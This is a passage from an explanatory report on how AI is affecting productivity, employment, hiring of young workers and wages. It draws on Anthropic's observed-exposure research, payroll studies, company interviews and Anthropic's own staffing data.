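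The scenarios differ mainly in how much work AI does. In *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), AI handles 4% of the economy's tasks by 2030 in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and nearly a third in the extreme one. The substantial scenario's 12% is close to the 11% of working time that AI would have to speed up fivefold to produce Anthropic's 1.8 points a year. But the total gain in that scenario is 8.3%, compared with about 20% in Anthropic's calculation. The lower elasticity probably accounts for part of the difference, though the two models also differ in other ways.

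Forecasters expect less than a doubling of productivity growth. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. AI could contribute 1.8 percentage points of that only if the economy would grow by just 0.7% without it.

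Official statistics don't yet show a clear acceleration in productivity growth. American output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That equals the average since 1947. Adding 1.8 points to recent growth would have produced a rise of about 3.6%. One year of data can't rule out Anthropic's estimate, because adoption may start slowly and productivity growth varies from year to year for other reasons.

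## Have workers in the most affected occupations gained or lost?

If Claude halves the time an accounting firm needs for a tax return, the accountants might earn more or go home earlier. The firm might keep their pay the same and take on more clients, or charge each client less. It might hire one fewer graduate next year, and it will pay Anthropic for Claude. The conversations in Anthropic's logs could be the same in every case, so heavy use shows where people apply AI but not who benefits from it.

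Finding out who benefits requires data on jobs and pay. The best data so far cover employment, and the results differ between experienced workers and people trying to start a career.

### Observed exposure

To study how AI affects employment, economists first have to decide which occupations it affects most. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), who both work at Anthropic, proposed a measure called observed exposure in *Labor market impacts of AI*, published in March.

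They started with ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory then checked which of the feasible tasks people were actually using Claude for at work, with Anthropic's data from August and November 2025. In simplified form, the measure is:

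observed exposure = sum over tasks of (share of working time × weight)

The weight is 1 for automated use, 0.5 for augmentation, and 0 if the task isn't feasible or has too little work-related use. The table shows the calculation for an imaginary customer service job.

| Task | Share of time | Feasible for AI? | Use at work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine questions | 50% | Yes | Automated | 50% |
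| Writing up difficult cases | 20% | Yes | Augmentation | 10% |
| Approving refunds | 20% | Yes | Too little to count | 0% |
| Helping customers in person | 10% | No | – | 0% |

AI could in theory speed up tasks that fill 90% of this worker's time, but observed exposure is only 60%. Authorizing drug refills is a real example of the gap. Eloundou and colleagues gave the task the top rating, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do it. Legal rules, missing software or the need for a human check can keep people from using AI for a task it could do.

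Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives came next, and data entry keyers were at 67%. If each task counted as either fully automated or fully augmentative, a score of 75% would mean that automated tasks take up at least half of a programmer's time. A task counts once enough people use Claude for it, even if most programmers still do it themselves, so the score doesn't mean that Claude does three-quarters of the average programmer's work.

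Observed exposure was 33% for the computer and mathematical group as a whole, compared with theoretical exposure of 94%. Thirty percent of American workers, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had no observed exposure.

Just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more on average than workers with no exposure. They were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree (17.4% against 4.5%). They were also 16 percentage points more likely to be women, although women made up only 12% of the Claude users in Anthropic's June survey. AI may therefore be changing some women's jobs mainly through other people's use of it.

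The measure involves many judgment calls, such as how much use is enough and how much less weight to give augmentation than automation. Massenkoff and McCrory tried many alternatives, and the ranking of occupations barely changed. But every version relied on Claude traffic, so these tests can't show how the ranking would change with data from another company.

Observed exposure is weakly correlated with lower job growth in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecasts. For every additional 10 percentage points of exposure, projected employment growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. At that rate, an occupation with programmers' exposure would grow 4.5 points less over the decade than one with none. Yin and Ogut found a similar link using their Claude-based score, but it shrank by nearly half when they reweighted the score to the American workforce. The forecasts are weak evidence in any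 case. Massenkoff and McCrory note that past ones predicted job growth hardly better than extending existing trends.

### Unemployment

Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment as their main outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and doesn't have one. A fall in job postings, by contrast, can be harmless if workers find similar jobs elsewhere. The data come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government household survey that asks unemployed people about their last job.

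They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure:

effect = (change in exposed workers' unemployment rate) − (change in unexposed workers' unemployment rate)

If unemployment rose by half a point in both groups after ChatGPT's release, the estimated effect would be zero. Comparing the groups keeps a general slowdown from looking like an effect of AI, but it would also hide any harm AI did to both groups equally.

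Unemployment rose slightly more among exposed workers, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference stayed flat or turned negative wherever Massenkoff and McCrory set the cutoff for "exposed", from the top half of workers to the top 5%. Claims for unemployment insurance showed no clear effect either.

Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their test could detect only differences in unemployment of about one percentage point or more. It would have detected mass layoffs: if employers had laid off everyone in the most exposed tenth of jobs, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would have risen from 3% to 43%. It would also have detected a white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, with the rate doubling from 3% to 6%. But from a starting rate of 3%, unemployment among exposed workers could have risen by nearly a third without a clear result.

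### Hiring of young workers

Unemployment figures can also miss people who never get a first job. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer has no previous occupation in the survey, and may go back to school or work in a shop instead.

Massenkoff and McCrory therefore measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in the most exposed occupations. From 2024, these starts fell behind those in unexposed occupations, where about 2% of young workers started a job each month. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate of starts in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. If the 2022 rate was also about 2%, the drop would mean roughly three fewer starts a month for every 1,000 young workers. They found no such drop for workers over 25.

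The 14% figure is barely statistically significant, and the survey sometimes records job changes wrongly. The people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or returned to school, so Massenkoff and McCrory can't tell how many were worse off.

The original chart of this result had its labels reversed, so it seemed to show hiring falling in unexposed jobs. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the chart on 8 March. In the corrected version, Anthropic gives the same 14% decline for exposed occupations.

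### Payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports a larger decline, based on monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The records cover millions of workers at tens of thousands of companies, up to September 2025.

In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 6% from late 2022, while employment of older workers grew by 6% to 9%. Young people in less exposed jobs, such as nursing aide, did about as well as their older colleagues.

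The study's best-known figure is a 16% decline in employment for young workers in exposed occupations, relative to those in less exposed ones. For example, if a hospital employs 12% fewer young programmers than before and 5% more young nursing aides, its employment of young programmers has fallen by 16% relative to that of young aides, because 0.88 ÷ 1.05 is 0.84. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also express the decline as 15 log points, which converts to about 14%.

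This figure comes from comparing workers within the same company in the same month. If rising interest rates make a hospital cut every kind of job by a tenth, the comparison between its programmers and aides shows no effect. For older age groups, the same comparison gave much smaller differences that were not statistically significant.

This decline is about the size one would expect from Massenkoff and McCrory's hiring result. If half of a group of 100 young workers in exposed jobs quit or turn 26 each year, employers have to hire 50 a year to keep the group the same size. If hiring falls by 14%, to 43 a year, the group shrinks to 93 after one year and about 90 after two, and eventually settles at 86. A lasting 14% fall in hiring therefore eventually reduces employment by 14%, even without layoffs. The agreement between the two studies is useful because one relies on a household survey and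 the other on company payrolls, but each figure is imprecise and the studies define exposure differently.

In occupations where few workers have college degrees, employment in more and less exposed jobs diverged for workers up to age 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect these workers less than it protects those in occupations with more graduates. A customer service representative with ten years in the job may therefore be in a weaker position than a software developer with the same experience.

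### Automation, augmentation and Anthropic's data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's usage data to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those where they mostly work with it (augmentation). Young workers' employment fell in the first group and grew in the occupations with the most augmentation.

One would expect this if AI replaces workers when it automates their tasks and makes them more useful when it augments their work. But Claude's users include students and hobbyists, so an occupation could look automated even if its own workers don't use Claude that way. Also, tasks that people can hand over in one instruction are often routine, and employers might have been employing fewer young people for routine work even without AI.

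Doubts about who uses Claude weaken the finding about automation much more than the finding that young workers in exposed occupations lost ground. The main 16% decline is based on the basic exposure ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, which contain no usage data.

### Did AI cause the decline?

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back, which would hurt young programmers even without AI. Comparing workers within a company removes changes that affect all of its staff, but not a fall in demand for programmers specifically. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without technology firms, then without computing occupations, and then without jobs that people can do remotely. The pattern remained each time, so the end of the technology boom can't be the whole explanation.

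They also considered whether the pandemic had left recent graduates less prepared. If so, the decline should appear mainly in occupations that need a degree, but it also appeared in those that don't. Before language models came into wide use, the same exposure ratings did not predict how young workers would fare, even during the pandemic's surge in unemployment.

The decline's timing is a harder problem, because it began around late 2022 and early 2023, when few companies could have replaced anyone with a chatbot. According to figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on a standard software engineering test in 2023 and 71.7% a year later. Employers may have hired less because they expected AI to improve, but the earliest part of the decline probably had other causes as well. In Massenkoff and McCrory's data, the series diverge only in 2024, which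 fits the growth in AI's abilities better.

Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, found that conditions in AI-exposed job markets had already worsened before ChatGPT's release, and that the release brought no major deterioration. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, reports that Frank's paper was still in peer review in October. Frank also pointed to "AI-washing," in which executives cite AI as the reason for layoffs they would have made anyway.

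Both accounts could be partly right. Higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom may have started a slump in exposed occupations, and AI may have made it last longer for young people. Yin and Ogut found with most of their scores that exposed occupations were already on a different trend before 2023, so simply comparing the years before and after ChatGPT's release is unreliable. The earlier trend doesn't explain why older workers in the same occupations and companies did so much better than younger ones, although companies that want to shrink slowly often do it by not hiring.

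### Small effects in the wider economy

The evidence of harm is weaker for workers as a whole. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab tracked the mix of occupations in the United States up to 2025, reasoning that any major restructuring by AI would change it. According to Massenkoff and McCrory, Gimbel's team found nothing remarkable.

McCrory reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 after reviewing 18 months of Anthropic's research. Fortune (2026) quotes him as seeing no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" so far, and notes that unemployment was 4.2% in June. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology. Amodei was describing a possible future, so his statement is compatible with McCrory's.

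The national unemployment rate is also a poor measure of how new entrants are faring. People aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the labor force, and only some of them look for work in exposed occupations, so their prospects could worsen considerably while the overall rate barely moved.

Companies report fewer job cuts than they had predicted. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 32% of last year's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In this year's survey, 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change.

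*New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)* (Hale, 2026) describes a study in which employment at the companies that adopted AI most intensively rose by around 10% in their first two years of using it. This doesn't show that AI created the jobs, because successful companies can more easily afford both new software and new staff. An adopter that wins customers from a rival may also add jobs while the rival loses them.

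The technology industry looks worse. Fortune (2026) counted about 120,000 layoffs there by late June, 8,000 of them at Meta. The total is close to that for all of 2025. Such counts don't measure how many of the jobs AI took over. Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) cites an estimate by SignalFire, an investment firm, that entry-level hiring at 12 large technology companies has fallen by about 65% since 2019. The comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, so it mixes any effect of AI with the pandemic boom and the cutbacks that followed. Still, it shows that there are far fewer openings at companies where many programmers used to start their careers.

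### Interviews at 58 companies

National data can show that hiring has slowed but not why a particular company hired fewer people. Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published on 23 November 2026, draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, ranging from AI startups to law firms, manufacturers and trucking companies. Massenkoff and McCrory were two of its three authors.

In *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, Neely (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the companies studied were hiring less because of AI, while only two described eliminating someone's job. Most of the hiring reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

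People who already have jobs lose little from either practice. Those who would have filled the new positions lose an opportunity, but they don't appear in layoff counts, and nobody can say exactly who they are. The numbers also depend on managers' guesses about how many people they would have hired without AI, and a manager may attribute to AI a decision that had more to do with weak sales.

Two of the companies show how this affects beginners. One set up an agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it no longer needed junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. Neely objects that junior analysts learn to question the results by writing and defending such queries. If many companies made the same decision, they could save money now but find few experienced analysts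 to hire in ten years.

Many companies also cut back on contractors, especially abroad, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*. American household surveys and payroll records don't include contractors in other countries. The studies that find small effects may therefore miss some of the people who have lost the most work.

A smaller number of companies said AI had led them to hire more. Interviewees also said most uses of AI added value by increasing output, not by reducing costs. Employees in sales, operations and finance built tools that would once have required a developer. Of about 100 AI-built programs that the researchers could classify, 80% automated work people had done by hand, and 20% replaced existing software.

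Experienced employees gained in some ways. Some companies gave them responsibility for a whole process, and others moved them to work that AI couldn't speed up, such as reviewing code or making sales decisions. But automation ordered by management could make employees feel insecure or watched, and some experts resisted it. More responsibility doesn't necessarily bring higher pay, and an employer that gets more output from the same staff keeps the extra income unless it raises wages or shortens hours.

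The researchers chose the companies for variety and don't treat them as representative. All of them are Anthropic's customers, so firms that tried AI and gave it up are missing. The interviews are better evidence of how companies reduce hiring than of how many do.

### Hiring at Anthropic

Anthropic has also studied its own staff. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) combined personnel records with data on Claude use, employee surveys and interviews. They report that by August 2026, the AI agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves.

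Between early 2025 and 2026, junior people fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of all its technical staff, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In an internal survey in April, about a third of the company's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

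Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that the junior percentages are shares, not numbers of people. Anthropic tripled in size and was hiring more technical staff than before. If its technical departments grew by more than half, they had more junior employees in 2026 than in early 2025, because 14% of 150 people and 21% of 100 people are both 21. The number of new junior hires fell unless total technical hiring at least tripled. Young engineers may therefore have had fewer openings at Anthropic even if more of them worked there.

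Experienced people gained from the change. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* cites an interview in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company was hiring more people with a great deal of experience "because the returns on intuition are much greater than before." A researcher who once needed a team to run experiments can now have Claude run many of them.

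Existing employees also had some protection. When the product designers who wrote short texts for Anthropic's website began using AI for them, the team started writing prompts and tests for Claude instead. Among people with at least a year at the company, monthly moves between departments were 50% more common in 2026 than in 2025. Reassigning people is much easier in a company that is tripling in size than in one that isn't growing.

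The higher output also had downsides for employees. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, though part of the increase came from the company's growth. Supervising agents and building tools to monitor them took up 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude, up from 10%. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes one employee on the "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything.

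Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the report read like the work of a company that wants to sell shares, and that no outside auditor had assessed it. Anthropic was then preparing to list on the stock market. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, said it was shortsighted to move development work to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Bot Mutiny relays both comments from the Guardian.

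Posada's objection applies more to Anthropic's explanation than to its hiring figures. A company that sells AI benefits if investors believe that AI made its staff more productive and junior employees less necessary. Fast-growing companies often look for experienced people for other reasons, such as having no time to train beginners. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools, which is better evidence than a company average. But this doesn't show how many juniors Anthropic would have hired without Claude.

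### What Claude's users expect

The people who use Claude most are fairly confident about their own careers. In Anthropic's survey for the June 2026 edition, 57% of respondents felt AI had made their skills more valuable, and 68% said they learned more with it. Most also reported working faster (86%), taking on a wider range of work (82%) and doing better work (69%).

Only 10% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year. That is slightly below the rate at which Americans actually lose jobs, though people in stable office work normally face a lower risk than average. Of that 10%, 38% gave AI as a reason, or about 4% of all respondents.

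Respondents were more worried about others than about themselves, and most of all about junior colleagues. Over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing their job in the next year. Early-career respondents were the most concerned about job loss and reported that AI could do the largest share of their work. People with at least 15 years of experience estimated that share to be about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did.

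In the payroll study, young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell by 6% over nearly three years, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to slower hiring. People who fear for their junior colleagues are therefore right that hiring has slowed, but they overestimate the risk of layoffs, since junior employees who already have jobs are safer than those still looking for one.

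People who hand over the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. They were also more likely to feel that their skills had gained value. This optimism and the payroll study's finding that young workers lost jobs where AI automates can both be true, because the person who automates a task is often not the person who used to do it. For example, executives who query a database with AI may reasonably feel more capable, but a survey of Claude users wouldn't include the analyst they decided not to hire.

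Enthusiasm could also explain the result, since people who like AI may both delegate more and expect more from it. Anthropic tried to account for this by comparing people who had used Claude for similar lengths of time, and the result hardly changed, but length of use is only a rough guide to enthusiasm. People may also not notice when their skills weaken, so their answers about learning don't rule out that heavy delegation erodes skills.

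### Wages and profits

These studies contain much less evidence about pay than about jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory looked at unemployment and hiring, and the survey covered people's expectations rather than their earnings. The most direct evidence comes from the payroll records, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in salary trends between more and less exposed occupations, among both young and older workers.

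Employers rarely cut the pay of existing employees, so a fall in demand often shows up first in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give this as one possible reason for the similar salary trends. Another is that AI may raise some workers' pay and lower others' by about as much, which an average would hide. Experienced workers in exposed occupations have kept their jobs, but there is no clear sign that they have received raises.

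Salary records also leave out people who didn't get a job. Suppose a company has five junior employees earning $60,000 and five senior ones earning $120,000, an average of $90,000. If two of the juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, average pay rises to $97,500 although nobody earns more. The payroll study avoids most of this problem by looking at each age group separately, but it still doesn't measure the income of people who were never hired.

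Klein Teeselink and Carey found a somewhat different result for advertised wages, which rose slightly where AI took over the simpler part of a job. These wages apply to new hires, so they can change sooner than the salaries of existing staff.

Employers are the most plausible early winners, since they get more output while paying for fewer new hires. But higher output doesn't guarantee higher profits. Chen and Stratton found that software companies wrote more code without finishing significantly more work. Companies also have to pay for the AI, and if their competitors adopt the same tools, they may have to pass the savings on to customers.

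AI companies can gain even if their customers don't, because customers pay for Claude before they know whether it will make them money. More valuable work also tends to involve more use of Claude. In the June data, work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens, the units in which Anthropic measures text, as those matched to the worst-paid third. API customers pay more when they use more tokens. But these figures come from chat and Cowork, where Anthropic bears the extra computing cost for subscribers on flat-fee plans, so they don't show how much of the value Anthropic keeps.

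In the study of its own workforce, Anthropic suggested that technology companies give employees shares, so that workers benefit when AI raises profits. According to Bot Mutiny, the company found it "difficult to imagine" pro-worker adoption of AI without employee shares. Shares would help people who already work at a successful company, but not the graduates it no longer hires or the contractors it has stopped using.
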